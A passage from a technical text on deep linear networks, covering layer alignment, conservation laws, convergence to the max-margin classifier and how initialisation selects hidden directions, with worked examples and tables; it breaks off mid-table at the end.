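The proof compares neighbouring layers, using $W_kW_k^T=W_{k+1}^TW_{k+1}-\Delta_k$. Apply both sides to $q_{k+1}$, the leading input direction of the later layer. The left side gives at most $\sigma_k^2$ and the right side at least $\sigma_{k+1}^2-\|\Delta_k\|_2$, so

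$$\sigma_k^2\ge\sigma_{k+1}^2-\|\Delta_k\|_2 .$$

The trace gives $\|W_k\|_F^2=\|W_{k+1}\|_F^2-\mathrm{tr}\,\Delta_k$. Subtracting, we find that the squared norm outside the leading direction can be larger in layer $k$ than in layer $k+1$ by at most $\|\Delta_k\|_2-\mathrm{tr}\,\Delta_k$. In the last layer, which is a row, it is zero. Adding up these allowances from the last layer down to layer $k$ gives at most $D$. (With several outputs the last layer need not have rank one, and this argument has no starting point.)

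A similar comparison shows that adjacent directions match. Applied to $p_k$, the conservation law gives

$$\|W_{k+1}p_k\|^2\ge\sigma_k^2-\|W_k(0)\|_2^2 ,$$

so the next layer must stretch $p_k$ almost as much as layer $k$ stretched its own leading input. But layer $k+1$ is nearly rank one, and it stretches strongly only along $q_{k+1}$. Working this out gives

$$(q_{k+1}\cdot p_k)^2\ge1-\frac{D+\|W_k(0)\|_2^2+\|W_{k+1}(0)\|_2^2}{\|W_{k+1}\|_2^2}.$$

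The numerator is fixed and the denominator grows, so the two directions coincide in the limit, up to sign. If they converge, their common limit is the hidden direction $v_k$.

For example, if $D=0.5$ and a layer has $\|W_k\|_F^2=50$, at most 0.5 of the 50, or 1%, lies outside the leading direction. If each layer started with $\|W_k(0)\|_2^2\le0.25$, the leading directions of adjacent layers differ by at most about 8 degrees once both layers reach this size.

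An ordinary run can reach a squared norm of 50 only if the data has a small margin. With three nearly aligned layers, that norm gives $\|w\|\approx50^{3/2}\approx354$. On the example dataset, whose best margin is $\sqrt3$, every $w\cdot z_i$ would then be about 612 and the loss about $10^{-266}$, which no ordinary run reaches. On data with a margin of 0.05, the same norm gives $w\cdot z_i\approx18$ at the support vectors and a loss of about $2\times10^{-8}$ on each. So unless the margin is small, close alignment at practical losses depends on starting with a small $D$.

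### Why the layers grow

The bounds are useful only if every layer grows. Ji and Telgarsky prove that this happens for gradient flow on separable data if the starting gradient is nonzero and the starting loss is no higher than that of the zero map. If all the layer norms stayed below some fixed size, the gradient norm would stay above a positive constant. The loss would then fall at at least a constant rate and eventually become negative, which is impossible. So at least one layer grows without bound, and the others grow with it because the differences between the layers' squared norms stay constant during training.

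Large layers do not by themselves make $w$ large, because two large matrices can multiply to zero. Alignment rules this out: if each layer's leading output direction nearly matches the next layer's leading input direction, the norm of the product is close to the product of the norms. Suppose now that the loss stayed above some positive level. The gradient with respect to $w$ would stay away from zero, and the gradient with respect to $W_1$, whose norm is

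$$\|\Gamma_1\|_F=\|W_L\cdots W_2\|\,\|g\|,$$

would eventually stay large. The loss would again have to become negative. It therefore goes to zero, and the direction of $w$ and the leading input direction of $W_1$ become the same up to sign. (For the exponential and logistic losses Ji and Telgarsky go on to identify this direction as the max-margin one.)

The condition on the starting loss matters. A network with one input, one output and a hidden layer of several neurons multiplies its input by the dot product $w_1\cdot w_2$ of two weight vectors. If the loss is $e^{-w_1\cdot w_2}$ and training starts with $w_2=-w_1\ne0$, the layers are balanced, but the loss exceeds 1, the loss of the zero map. Gradient flow preserves $w_2=-w_1$ and shrinks both vectors towards zero, so the loss never falls below 1. Throughout training, the layers are rank one and aligned, but the classifier is wrong on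 every example.

### An unbalanced start on the example dataset

Setting A from the previous section, which copies the input through two hidden layers and averages at the end, is a badly unbalanced way of computing $\hat w$. One can follow gradient flow from it exactly. Both data points have the same $w\cdot z_i$ and the gradient is along $(1,1,1)$, so training changes only the leading singular value in each layer. These values, $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$, start at 1, 1 and $1/\sqrt3$, and the conservation law keeps $s_1=s_2$ and $s_2^2-s_3^2=\tfrac23$.

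The middle layer $W_2$ starts as the identity, and three of its four singular values stay equal to 1 throughout training, so the squared norm outside its leading direction stays at 3. (The constant $D$ is 5.67 here, a little under twice the true value.) $W_2$ has rank 4 at every finite time, and only the normalized matrix $W_2/\|W_2\|_F$ approaches rank one.

The following table shows how slowly this happens with the exponential loss, and what changes if every starting weight is ten times smaller.

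| Loss | $\Vert W_2\Vert_F^2$ from setting A | Share outside leading direction | $\Vert W_2\Vert_F^2$ from setting A × 0.1 | Share outside leading direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| at the start | 4.00 | 75% | 0.04 | 75% |
| $10^{-2}$ | 5.35 | 56% | 2.14 | 1.4% |
| $10^{-6}$ | 7.36 | 41% | 4.16 | 0.7% |
| $10^{-12}$ | 9.67 | 31% | 6.47 | 0.5% |

Both runs have the max-margin direction from start to finish, so their classifiers can't be used to tell them apart. Even at a loss of $10^{-12}$, the middle layer of the run with larger starting weights has nearly a third of its squared norm in directions that contribute nothing to the output. The run with smaller starting weights gets most of its alignment before the loss reaches $10^{-2}$, while the weights are growing from 0.1 to ordinary size.

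### The synthetic experiment

Ji and Telgarsky trained a 4-layer linear network and a single-layer one on the same synthetic separable data. Both converged to the same max-margin classifier. In all four layers of the deeper network, the ratio $\|W_k\|_2/\|W_k\|_F$, which is 1 for a rank-one matrix, converged to 1 as the loss fell.

This ratio understates how much of the squared norm lies outside the leading direction. That share is 1 minus the square of the ratio, so a ratio of 0.99 still leaves 2% outside. At a loss of $10^{-6}$, the two runs in the table have ratios of 0.77 and 0.996 in the middle layer.

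The ratio also describes each layer separately, so it cannot show whether the leading directions of neighbouring layers match. To check this, Ji and Telgarsky trained a 3-layer network on two well-separated circles of points and plotted the data after each layer. With each layer, the circles flattened further towards a line along that layer's leading output direction, and the next layer's leading input direction lay along the same line. The plots support the theorem for small synthetic problems, but they do not show how large the starting weights can be in a practical run if the layers are still to align.

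### What finite steps do to the law

Gradient descent with step size $\eta$ breaks the law slightly. When we expand the products after one step, the terms proportional to $\eta$ cancel as before and leave

$$\Delta_k^{\text{new}}=\Delta_k+\eta^2\big(\Gamma_{k+1}^T\Gamma_{k+1}-\Gamma_k\Gamma_k^T\big).$$

The drift per step is of order $\eta^2$, but it may add up over many steps. Marcotte and colleagues bound the expected drift under stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each gradient from a random batch of data. If we assume only that the gradients stay bounded, their bound grows linearly with the number of steps if the step size is constant and stays finite if it decays like $1/t$.

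On separable data the gradients shrink, which allows a better bound. Ji and Telgarsky use a smooth loss such as the logistic loss and reduce the step size as the weights grow, so that each step lowers the loss by at least $\tfrac\eta2$ times the squared norm of the gradient. The loss can fall by at most its starting value, so the sum of $\eta^2$ times the squared gradient norm is at most twice that value when $\eta\le1$. The bound on the squared norm outside the leading direction becomes the constant $D+2\mathcal L(0)$, which does not matter in the limit. Here $\mathcal L(0)$ is the starting loss averaged over the data.

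For a small start, though, $2\mathcal L(0)$ is about $2\log2\approx1.39$, which could be much larger than $D$. The same calculation gives a tighter bound of $2\eta\,\mathcal L(0)$ on the drift when no step exceeds $\eta$. With three layers, the logistic loss and inputs of length at most 1, Ji and Telgarsky's rule never allows a step above about 0.044, so the drift adds at most about 0.06. Their rule requires much smaller steps than are usual in practice, since with three layers the permitted step shrinks like the inverse fourth power of the layer norm.

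The drift can either reduce or create imbalance. Hofmann (2026), in *The Map Behind the Flow*, works out both effects for squared loss, and the algebra carries over to other losses. With two single weights, each step multiplies $b^2-a^2$ by $1-\eta^2\ell'(ab)^2$, so moderate steps slowly balance the weights. If the first layer is a vector $x$ feeding one neuron, each step also adds

$$\eta^2\big(\|x\|^2\|g\|^2-(x\cdot g)^2\big)$$

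to its squared norm relative to the next layer's. This term is positive whenever the gradient is not parallel to $x$, so turning the classifier makes the first layer heavier.

Layers can be exactly aligned even when they are not exactly balanced. From a least-norm start, the gradient for each layer above the first is a multiple of $v_jv_{j-1}^T$, and the gradient for the first layer has output direction $v_1$. A finite step therefore changes the norms and the direction of $w$, but every layer remains rank one and matched to its neighbours. Radhakrishnan, Nichani and colleagues prove in *On Alignment in Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2020) that a network with one output has such a start for any dataset and loss on which gradient descent drives the loss to zero.

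Large steps can remove the imbalance between layers in some problems. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Linear Networks Beyond the Edge of Stability* (Ghosh, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) studied deep networks that factorise a matrix under squared loss. With small steps, the gap between the layers' squared singular values stayed roughly constant. With steps somewhat too large for the weights to settle at a minimum, the weights oscillated and the gap decayed to zero. This decay depends on the weights oscillating around a finite minimum, and separable classification has no finite minimum.

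### Constrained layers

The matrix law assumes that training can change every entry of a layer independently. In a convolutional layer, which slides one small filter across its input, many entries share a weight and most are zero. Training then moves $W_k$ along a projection of $\Gamma_k$ onto matrices with this structure, and the projected gradients generally don't satisfy the identity $W_{k+1}^T\Gamma_{k+1}=\Gamma_kW_k^T$.

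The law for norms still holds, because the network's output is linear in the free parameters $\theta_k$ of each layer. This means that $\theta_k\cdot\partial\mathcal L/\partial\theta_k$ equals $w\cdot\nabla\mathcal L(w)$ for every $k$, so all the values of $\|\theta_k\|^2$ change at the same rate. Du and colleagues prove this for any pattern of missing or shared weights. The layers still grow together, but this no longer pushes them towards rank one. In a diagonal network, for example, each hidden layer needs three nonzero entries to use all three inputs, so it has rank 3. If the network computes a multiple of $\hat w$ with equal weights, two-thirds of the squared norm of each hidden layer lies outside any one direction, however large the weights become.

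Radhakrishnan and colleagues prove a stronger negative result about alignment for networks with as many outputs as inputs. They call such a network aligned if each layer's left singular vectors can serve as the next layer's right singular vectors, a definition that allows layers of any rank. If the layers are $k\times k$ matrices from a family with fewer than $k-1$ free parameters, a network that fits at least $k$ generic training pairs with zero squared error cannot be aligned unless every layer is a multiple of the identity.

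Alignment is typically impossible here because the first layer has too few parameters. A set of $k$ generic training pairs completely determines the end-to-end map, and in an aligned network the first layer must have the same singular input directions as this map. For a typical map, no choice of the layer's parameters achieves this. For images of 4 by 4 pixels and a single 3 by 3 filter, $k=16$ and the layer has 9 parameters, so 16 generic images with generic targets are enough to rule out alignment.

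Alignment also broke down in experiments outside the theorem's range. One network had layers with 7 free parameters and factorised a $4\times4$ matrix, and another was a convolutional network that learned to reproduce a single handwritten digit. These results show that the alignment theorem for fully connected layers does not automatically extend to other kinds of layers. However, they concern squared loss and many outputs, so a convolutional classifier with one output might still align on separable data.

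## Which classifier a fully connected network reaches

Once the layers of a fully connected network with one output have aligned, the classifier is the direction $v_0$ to which the first layer responds. This direction depends only on the data, and at every depth it is the same max-margin direction that a single layer reaches.

### The theorem

The most complete statement comes from Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*. Train by gradient flow with the exponential or logistic loss, and suppose that at some time the total loss is below $\ell(0)$, the loss of a single point when the network outputs zero. This threshold is 1 for the exponential loss and $\log 2\approx0.69$ for the logistic loss, and a total below it means that every point is on the correct side. Then there are unit vectors $v_1,\ldots,v_{L-1}$, with $v_L=1$, such that

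$$\frac{W_j}{\|W_j\|_F}\to v_jv_{j-1}^T\quad\text{for every layer},\qquad \frac{w}{\|w\|}\to v_0=\frac{\hat w}{\|\hat w\|},$$

where $\hat w$ is the max-margin vector. The theorem asks nothing of the depth, the hidden widths or the balance of the starting weights. The start can influence $v_1,\ldots,v_{L-1}$, but it has no effect on $v_0$.

On the example dataset, every such network converges in direction to $(1,1,1)/\sqrt3$. A network that starts at $w=(3,0,0)$ initially labels the new point $(1,-1,-1)$ as $+1$, but at any depth it eventually labels it $-1$.

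### Why small weights mean a large margin

The short reason is that the least total squared norm of any weights that produce $w$, $L\|w\|^{2/L}$, increases with $\|w\|$ alone. Consider the margin problem for the weights themselves:

$$\min\ \sum_j\|W_j\|_F^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\cdot z_i\ge1\ \text{ for every } i .$$

At every depth, the least-norm weights that satisfy the constraints produce $\hat w$, the shortest $w$ that satisfies them. If the network's weights converge in direction to such a solution during training, its classifier is the max-margin one.

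Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks*, turned this connection between weight norm and margin into a theorem. They proved that the limiting direction of the weights is a stationary point of the weight problem, meaning that some multiple of it meets the first-order conditions. They could not show in general that gradient descent finds a best solution, because the problem is not convex. The proof covers any network in which multiplying all the weights by $c$ multiplies $w$ by a fixed power of $c$. It assumes that the loss goes to zero, that the weights converge in direction to a separator, and that the gradient with respect to $w$ converges in direction. The theorem excludes a negligible set of datasets and starting weights.

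Gunasekar and colleagues warn that a stationary point of the weight problem can produce a $w$ with no special status, and they therefore treat each architecture separately. In a fully connected network, some short algebra rules this out. At a stationary point there are multipliers $\lambda_i\ge0$, zero except where $w\cdot z_i=1$, such that the weights equal $\sum_i\lambda_i$ times the gradient of $w\cdot z_i$. With $s=\sum_i\lambda_iz_i$, this condition reads, layer by layer,

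$$W_j=(W_L\cdots W_{j+1})^T\,s^T\,(W_{j-1}\cdots W_1)^T .$$

Let $a=W_L\cdots W_2$. The first layer is then $W_1=a^Ts^T$, and so

$$w^T=aW_1=\|a\|^2s^T .$$

Hence $w$ is a combination of support vectors with non-negative coefficients and, as in the one-layer case, this makes it $\hat w$.

The layer equations also give $W_{j+1}^TW_{j+1}=W_jW_j^T$, by the same cancellation used to prove the conservation law. The weights at a stationary point are therefore balanced, and when the network has one output, balanced weights have the least-norm form. So every stationary point of the weight problem is a global optimum. This agrees with the result of Vardi and colleagues that gradient flow approaches least-norm weights. A max-margin $w$ alone would not guarantee a global optimum, since setting A also computes $\hat w$ but has a much larger norm.

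### A proof from the dynamics

In their alignment paper, also from 2018, Ji and Telgarsky replaced Gunasekar and colleagues' assumptions about how training proceeds with the condition that, at initialization, the average loss is at most $\ell(0)$ and the gradient is nonzero. They identified the limit of $w$ by tracking the part of the first layer that does not lie along the max-margin direction.

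Let $\bar u=\hat w/\|\hat w\|$, let $w_\perp$ be the part of $w$ perpendicular to $\bar u$, and let $W_1^\perp$ be the first layer with the component of each row along $\bar u$ removed. Under gradient flow,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\|W_1^\perp\|_F^2=-2\,w_\perp\cdot\nabla\mathcal L(w),$$

so the sideways part of the first layer shrinks whenever the right-hand side is negative. It is negative when $w_\perp$ is large. The reason is that $\bar u$ is a positive combination of the support vectors, so moving $w$ sideways must reduce $w\cdot z_i$ for at least one of them, provided that the support vectors span the whole space. Let $\alpha>0$ be the reduction per unit of movement, for the worst-hit support vector and in the sideways direction where this is smallest. The exponential gives that point a large weight in the gradient, and the gradient pushes $w$ back. With $n$ points and the exponential loss, this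 push outweighs everything else once $w\cdot\bar u\ge0$ and $\|w_\perp\|\ge(1+\log n)/\alpha$.

If $W_1^\perp$ were a fixed fraction of a very large $W_1$, alignment would make $w_\perp$ large too, and $W_1^\perp$ could not grow. But $\|W_1\|_F$ goes to infinity, so $W_1^\perp$ must become a vanishing fraction of $W_1$.

In the example dataset, the only sideways direction within the plane of the data is $(0,1,-1)/\sqrt2$, up to sign. A unit step along it raises one of the two $w\cdot z_i$ by $\sqrt2$ and lowers the other by the same amount, so $\alpha=\sqrt2$ and the threshold is about 1.2. The two support vectors cannot span all three dimensions, but the proof also works if they span the same space as the whole dataset, as they do here.

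Adding the point $x_3=(5,0,0)$ with label $+1$ breaks even this relaxed condition. Since $\hat w\cdot x_3=5/3$, the new point is not a support vector and the max-margin classifier stays the same. The three points span the whole space, but the two support vectors span only a plane, so the 2018 theorem doesn't cover this dataset. The 2020 theorem does, because it has no condition on the support vectors and exempts no datasets.

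### Why the direction settles

The 2020 theorem rests on a general result for homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by $c>0$ multiplies the output by $c^L$. A deep linear network is homogeneous, with $L$ equal to its depth, and so are many nonlinear networks without bias terms. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, found a quantity that never decreases during the late phase of training. Write all the weights as one long vector $\theta$ and let $q_i=w\cdot z_i$. For the exponential loss, the quantity is the smoothed margin

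$$\tilde\gamma=\frac{\log(1/\mathcal L)}{\|\theta\|^L}.$$

The numerator is within $\log n$ of the smallest $q_i$, so as the weights grow, $\tilde\gamma$ approaches the smallest $q_i$ divided by $\|\theta\|^L$. This ratio is the network's margin normalized by the size of its weights.

To see why $\tilde\gamma$ cannot fall, note first that homogeneity gives $\theta\cdot\nabla q_i=Lq_i$. Each $q_i$ is at least $\log(1/\mathcal L)$, so under gradient flow

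$$\theta\cdot\dot\theta=L\sum_ie^{-q_i}q_i\ \ge\ L\,\mathcal L\log(1/\mathcal L).$$

This is positive once the loss is below 1. The loss falls at the rate $\|\dot\theta\|^2$, and $\|\dot\theta\|$ is at least its component along $\theta$. Therefore

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\log\frac1{\mathcal L}=\frac{\|\dot\theta\|^2}{\mathcal L\log(1/\mathcal L)}\ \ge\ \frac{L\|\dot\theta\|^2}{\theta\cdot\dot\theta}\ \ge\ \frac{L\,\theta\cdot\dot\theta}{\|\theta\|^2}=L\,\frac{d}{dt}\log\|\theta\| .$$

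The left side minus the right side is the derivative of $\log\tilde\gamma$, so the smoothed margin $\tilde\gamma$ never decreases. It strictly increases whenever the weights change direction, because the last inequality is then strict.

The smoothed margin has an upper limit, so the weights cannot keep turning quickly as they grow. Lyu and Li show that the weights nearly meet the first-order conditions when they turn slowly, and conclude that every limit point of $\theta/\|\theta\|$ is a stationary direction of the weight problem.

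A direction that circles forever has many limit points but no limit. Lyu and Li give a smooth homogeneous function, a version of the "Mexican hat", on which the direction of gradient flow circles in this way. To rule out such behaviour, Ji and Telgarsky in 2020 used a branch of geometry that studies classes of functions too regular to oscillate infinitely often. One such class contains polynomials, the exponential function and the loss of a deep linear network. For these functions, the distance that $\theta/\|\theta\|$ travels is at most a constant times a function of how much the smoothed margin can still grow, so the total distance is finite and the direction converges. Ji and Telgarsky also prove that the negative gradient converges to the same direction as the weights. The rank-one form of each layer then follows from writing out that layer's gradient.

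*A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks*, from the same year, gives another proof, using the fact that the output is linear in each layer's weights separately. For an input $x$, the output is an array $\mathbf M(x)$ with $L$ indices, multiplied by one vector of weights for each layer. In the limit, the layers point along singular vectors of $\mathbf M(u)$, where $u$ is the limiting direction of the negative gradient with respect to $w$. This means that multiplying the array by all but one of these vectors gives a multiple of the remaining one. For a general architecture, the theorem has to assume that $u$ exists. In a fully connected network, this follows from the convergence of the first layer, whose gradient has rows parallel to the gradient with respect to $w$. At depth 2, the equations determine the classifier but not the hidden direction $v_1$, which can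 be any unit vector because the array is a matrix whose singular values are all equal.

Later theorems extend the result to networks that are only approximately homogeneous. In a linear residual network, each hidden layer adds its input to its output, so a three-layer one computes $W_3(I+W_2)(I+W_1)x$. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) covers such networks if the loss becomes small enough, relative to the size of the weights, for the highest-degree term to dominate. The limiting direction of the weights is then a stationary point of the margin problem for that term alone. In the three-layer example, this term is $W_3W_2W_1x$, the ordinary fully connected network, so the residual network also converges to the max-margin classifier.

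Gradient descent with finite steps has similar guarantees. Lyu and Li's theorem covers smooth homogeneous networks trained with a sufficiently small constant step, and Cai and colleagues allow arbitrarily large steps under further technical conditions. *The late-stage training dynamics of (stochastic) subgradient descent on homogeneous neural networks* (2025) shows that the limit points are stationary directions even when each step uses a random part of the data, if the limiting margin is positive.

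Experiments suggest that directional convergence also occurs in cases that proofs don't cover. Ji and Telgarsky used stochastic gradient descent to train a homogeneous network (AlexNet without bias terms) and a non-homogeneous one (a standard DenseNet) to classify CIFAR10 images. In both, the normalised margins of the training images settled as the loss fell. Neither network is linear, though, so this does not imply that the margin is the largest possible.

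### A start that fails

All these results need the loss to get below a threshold, and from some starts it never does. The previous section gave one such start, with two opposite weight vectors. Its smallest form has two layers of one weight each, $w=ab$, and a single point $z=1$. With the exponential loss, gradient flow gives

$$\dot a=b\,e^{-ab},\qquad \dot b=a\,e^{-ab}.$$

Suppose that training starts at $a=1$ and $b=-1$. The sum $a+b$ changes at the rate $(a+b)e^{-ab}$, so it stays at zero. The difference $a-b$ changes at the rate $-(a-b)e^{-ab}$, so it decays. Both weights therefore shrink towards zero, and the loss falls from $e\approx2.72$ towards a limit of 1.

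The origin is a saddle. The loss increases away from it along the line $a=-b$, along which this run approaches it, and decreases along $a=b$. Any start off the line $a+b=0$ escapes. With $b=-0.99$, for example, the sum starts at 0.01 and grows, while the difference shrinks from 1.99. Their product, $a^2-b^2=0.0199$, is conserved, so they become equal at about 0.14. Then $b$ crosses zero, $w$ becomes positive, and the loss falls towards zero. The starting loss of 2.69 is well above the threshold, so a low starting loss is sufficient but not necessary.

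Larger networks with one output have the same kind of obstacle. All finite weights with zero gradient compute the zero map, whose average loss is $\ell(0)$. Gradient flow never raises the loss, so it cannot converge to such a point once the average loss is below $\ell(0)$. Ji and Telgarsky's 2018 theorem then shows that the loss goes to zero, so the total loss eventually falls below the threshold that the 2020 theorem requires. One way to satisfy the 2018 condition before training is to set $W_1=0$ and give the later layers a nonzero product. The initial average loss is then $\ell(0)$, but the gradient of the first layer is nonzero, so training can begin.

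### What depth changes

Depth changes the size of the weights and the speed of training. Once the layers have aligned and the starting imbalance has become negligible, each layer has norm close to $\|w\|^{1/L}$. Lyu and Li prove that

$$\mathcal L(t)=\Theta\!\left(\frac1{t\,(\log t)^{2-2/L}}\right),\qquad \|\theta(t)\|=\Theta\big((\log t)^{1/L}\big),$$

where $\Theta$ means that the two sides stay within constant factors of each other. For gradient descent, the sum of the step sizes takes the place of $t$. At depth 1 these are the familiar rates of $1/t$ for the loss and $\log t$ for the norm. The extra factor in the loss approaches $(\log t)^2$ as the depth increases.

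A balanced network whose $w$ already points along the max-margin direction shows where this factor comes from. If each layer has norm $c$ and the gradient with respect to $w$ has length $G$, then $c$ grows at the rate $c^{L-1}G$. Since $\|w\|=c^L$,

$$\frac{d\|w\|}{dt}=L\,\|w\|^{2-2/L}\,G .$$

A single layer would grow at the rate $G$. If all the points are support vectors and the margin is $\gamma$, then $G=\gamma\mathcal L$, and the loss falls at the rate $L\gamma^2\|w\|^{2-2/L}\mathcal L^2$. To leading order, $\|w\|$ is $(\log t)/\gamma$ at every depth. Substituting this into the rate for the loss gives Lyu and Li's rate.

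The following table gives the formula's results for the example dataset. Each network starts with balanced weights that compute $\hat w=(1/3,1/3,1/3)$, where the exponential loss is 0.74.

| Depth | Loss at $t=10^6$ | $\Vert w\Vert$ | Norm of each layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3.3\times10^{-7}$ | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 2 | $1.6\times10^{-8}$ | 10.7 | 3.3 |
| 3 | $4.6\times10^{-9}$ | 11.5 | 2.3 |
| 10 | $3.6\times10^{-10}$ | 13.0 | 1.3 |

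The advantage of depth depends on the weights starting at an ordinary size. When $\|w\|$ is small, the factor $\|w\|^{2-2/L}$ slows training. If every layer starts with norm 0.1, the three-layer network needs about 3 units of time to leave the neighbourhood of zero, and the ten-layer network needs about 3.6 million.

The direction of $w$ can also settle more slowly in a deeper network, even though its limit is the same. The vector $(2,-1,-1)$ is perpendicular to both data points, so training never changes the product of $W_1$ with it. Suppose that the network starts with balanced weights computing $w=(3,0,0)$, which is 54.7° from the max-margin direction. The unchanged product then makes the sine of this angle inversely proportional to the norm of the first layer:

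$$\sin(\text{angle})=\left(\frac{3}{\|w\|}\right)^{1/L}\sin54.7^\circ .$$

The angle therefore shrinks like $1/(\log t)^{1/L}$. The networks in the next table all start at this $w$, with a loss of 0.10, and train until the loss is $3.3\times10^{-7}$.

| Depth | Angle to the max-margin direction | Margin (best possible 1.73) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.2° | 1.67 |
| 2 | 26.5° | 1.55 |
| 3 | 32.3° | 1.46 |
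| 10 | 45.0° | 1.23 |

At this loss, the ten-layer network has covered less than a fifth of the angle to its limit. The general theorems don't give a rate at which the direction converges, and Ji and Telgarsky's 2020 paper lists this as an open problem. The slowdown in the table comes from a direction in which the data contribute nothing to the gradient, and it would be much weaker if the first layer had started with a smaller component in that direction.

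## Which weights the initialisation selects

Two runs of the same fully connected network can converge to the same classifier but compute it with different hidden neurons. In the limit, each layer is a multiple of $v_jv_{j-1}^T$, where the data determine only $v_0$ and the hidden directions $v_1,\ldots,v_{L-1}$ depend on the starting weights. With two layers and very small starting weights, $v_1$ has a short formula. If the starting weights are Gaussian, a symmetry argument gives the probability distribution of the hidden directions at any depth.

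### Rotating the start

Orthogonal changes of the hidden coordinates commute with gradient descent at any depth, by the same argument as for two layers. If an orthogonal matrix $O_j$ acts on each hidden layer, with $O_0$ and $O_L$ equal to the identity, then $W_j$ becomes $O_jW_jO_{j-1}^T$ and its gradient changes in the same way. Two runs whose initial weights are related by such a change therefore stay related by the same change throughout training, and where one run has hidden directions $v_j$, the other has $O_jv_j$.

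Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, use this fact for gradient flow on any differentiable convex function of the end-to-end map. The fact does not depend on small steps, because *Universal approximation and model compression for radial neural networks* (2021) proves that any orthogonal transformation that preserves the loss commutes with gradient descent at every learning rate. Wendin and Altafini add that the conserved imbalance matrices rotate along with the weights, so $\Delta_k$ becomes $O_k\Delta_kO_k^T$.

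Other invertible changes can alter not only the speed of a run but also the hidden direction it reaches, as an example below shows.

### One classifier for every angle

The simplest case is a two-layer network with two hidden neurons, trained on the example dataset with the exponential loss. Write $\hat g=(1,1,1)/\sqrt3$ and start from the balanced weights

$$W_2(0)=\delta(\cos\theta,\sin\theta),\qquad W_1(0)=W_2(0)^T\hat g^T .$$

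Then $w=\delta^2\hat g$, which already has the max-margin direction. Both points have the same $w\cdot z_i$, so the gradient with respect to $w$ lies along $\hat g$. Each layer's gradient is then a multiple of the layer itself. The weights keep the form above with $\delta$ replaced by a growing number $c(t)$, which satisfies

$$\dot c=2\sqrt3\,c\,e^{-\sqrt3c^2}.$$

The angle $\theta$ does not appear in this equation and never changes. When the loss reaches $10^{-6}$, $c$ is 2.89 for every $\theta$, and the weights are as follows.

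| $\theta$ | $W_2$ | Each entry in the two rows of $W_1$ | Hidden outputs on $x_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | (2.89, 0) | 1.67 and 0 | 5.01 and 0 |
| 45° | (2.05, 2.05) | 1.18 and 1.18 | 3.54 and 3.54 |
| 90° | (0, 2.89) | 0 and 1.67 | 0 and 5.01 |
| 135° | (−2.05, 2.05) | −1.18 and 1.18 | −3.54 and 3.54 |

All four networks output 14.5 on $x_1$ and agree on every other input. The first network uses only one of the two neurons, and the third uses only the other. In the fourth, the first neuron has a negative output on $x_1$ and the last layer reverses the sign.

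### A formula for small two-layer starts

Most starts are not balanced, and then the two layers begin with different opinions, so to speak, about the hidden direction: $W_2(0)^T$ points one way and the output of $W_1(0)$ another. If the start is small enough, we can work out how they settle. Multiply all the starting weights by a small number $\alpha$. While the weights are still small, $w$ is close to zero and its gradient is close to $\ell'(0)\sum_iz_i$. Let $\hat g$ now be the unit vector along $\sum_iz_i$, which is also the direction of the mean of the $z_i$, and let $\kappa=|\ell'(0)|\,\|\sum_iz_i\|$. To leading order, gradient flow gives

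$$\dot W_1=\kappa\,W_2^T\hat g^T,\qquad \dot W_2^T=\kappa\,W_1\hat g .$$

Write $a=W_2^T$ and $b=W_1\hat g$, two vectors with one entry per hidden neuron. Then $\dot a=\kappa b$ and $\dot b=\kappa a$, so the sum and the difference evolve separately:

$$a+b=e^{\kappa t}\,(a_0+b_0),\qquad a-b=e^{-\kappa t}\,(a_0-b_0).$$

The sum grows and the difference dies away. The rest of $W_1$, which acts on inputs perpendicular to $\hat g$, does not change at this order. So $a$ and $b$ both approach $\tfrac12e^{\kappa t}(a_0+b_0)$, and the hidden direction becomes

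$$v_1=\frac{W_2(0)^T+W_1(0)\hat g}{\|W_2(0)^T+W_1(0)\hat g\|}.$$

For this to be the direction at the end of training, later training must not turn it. The conservation law ensures this. Let $P$ project onto the hidden directions perpendicular to the current $W_2^T$. Multiplying $W_2^TW_2-W_1W_1^T=\Delta_1$ by $P$ on both sides removes the first term, and leaves $\|PW_1\|^2\le\|\Delta_1\|$. Only $PW_1$ can turn $W_2$, so its direction changes at a speed of at most

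$$\frac{\sqrt{\|\Delta_1\|}\;\|\nabla\mathcal L(w)\|}{\|W_2\|}.$$

The square root is of order $\alpha$. By Lyu and Li's rates for depth 2, the remaining factor decays like $1/(t(\log t)^{3/2})$ late in training, so its integral is finite. The total turn after the weights leave the neighbourhood of zero therefore vanishes as $\alpha\to0$.

The formula holds only if $a_0+b_0\neq0$. The initialisation that failed in the previous section, with weights 1 and −1, violates this condition, so nothing in it grows. Gaussian weights satisfy it with probability one.

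The mean of the $z_i$ need not point in the max-margin direction. Adding the point $x_3=(5,0,0)$ to the example dataset makes the sum $(7,2,2)$, which is 33° from $(1,1,1)$. From a small initialisation, $w$ first grows along $(7,2,2)$ and only later turns towards $(1,1,1)$. The hidden direction $v_1$ stays almost fixed as $w$ turns, because once $W_1$ is close to a multiple of $v_1\hat g^T$, its gradient is close to $v_1$ times a row vector. Such a gradient changes which inputs the layer responds to but not the direction of its output.

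### How early the direction settles

On the original two-point dataset, some unbalanced starts have an exact solution at every scale. Take

$$W_2(0)=\alpha(1,0),\qquad W_1(0)=\alpha\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\hat g^T .$$

The first hidden neuron has an outgoing weight and no incoming ones, and the second has incoming weights and no outgoing one. The gradient with respect to $w$ always lies along $\hat g$, so the equations for $a$ and $b$ keep their form and only $\kappa$ changes with time. Replacing $\kappa t$ by $s=\int\kappa\,dt$ gives

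$$W_2=\alpha(\cosh s,\sinh s),\qquad w=\alpha^2\sinh(2s)\,\hat g .$$

The direction of $W_2$ starts at 0° and tends to 45° for every $\alpha$, as the formula predicts. The scale $\alpha$ affects how much of this rotation happens before the loss starts to change.

| $\alpha$ | Angle of $W_2$ when the loss has fallen from 2 to 1.9 | Angle at loss $10^{-6}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8° | 41.6° |
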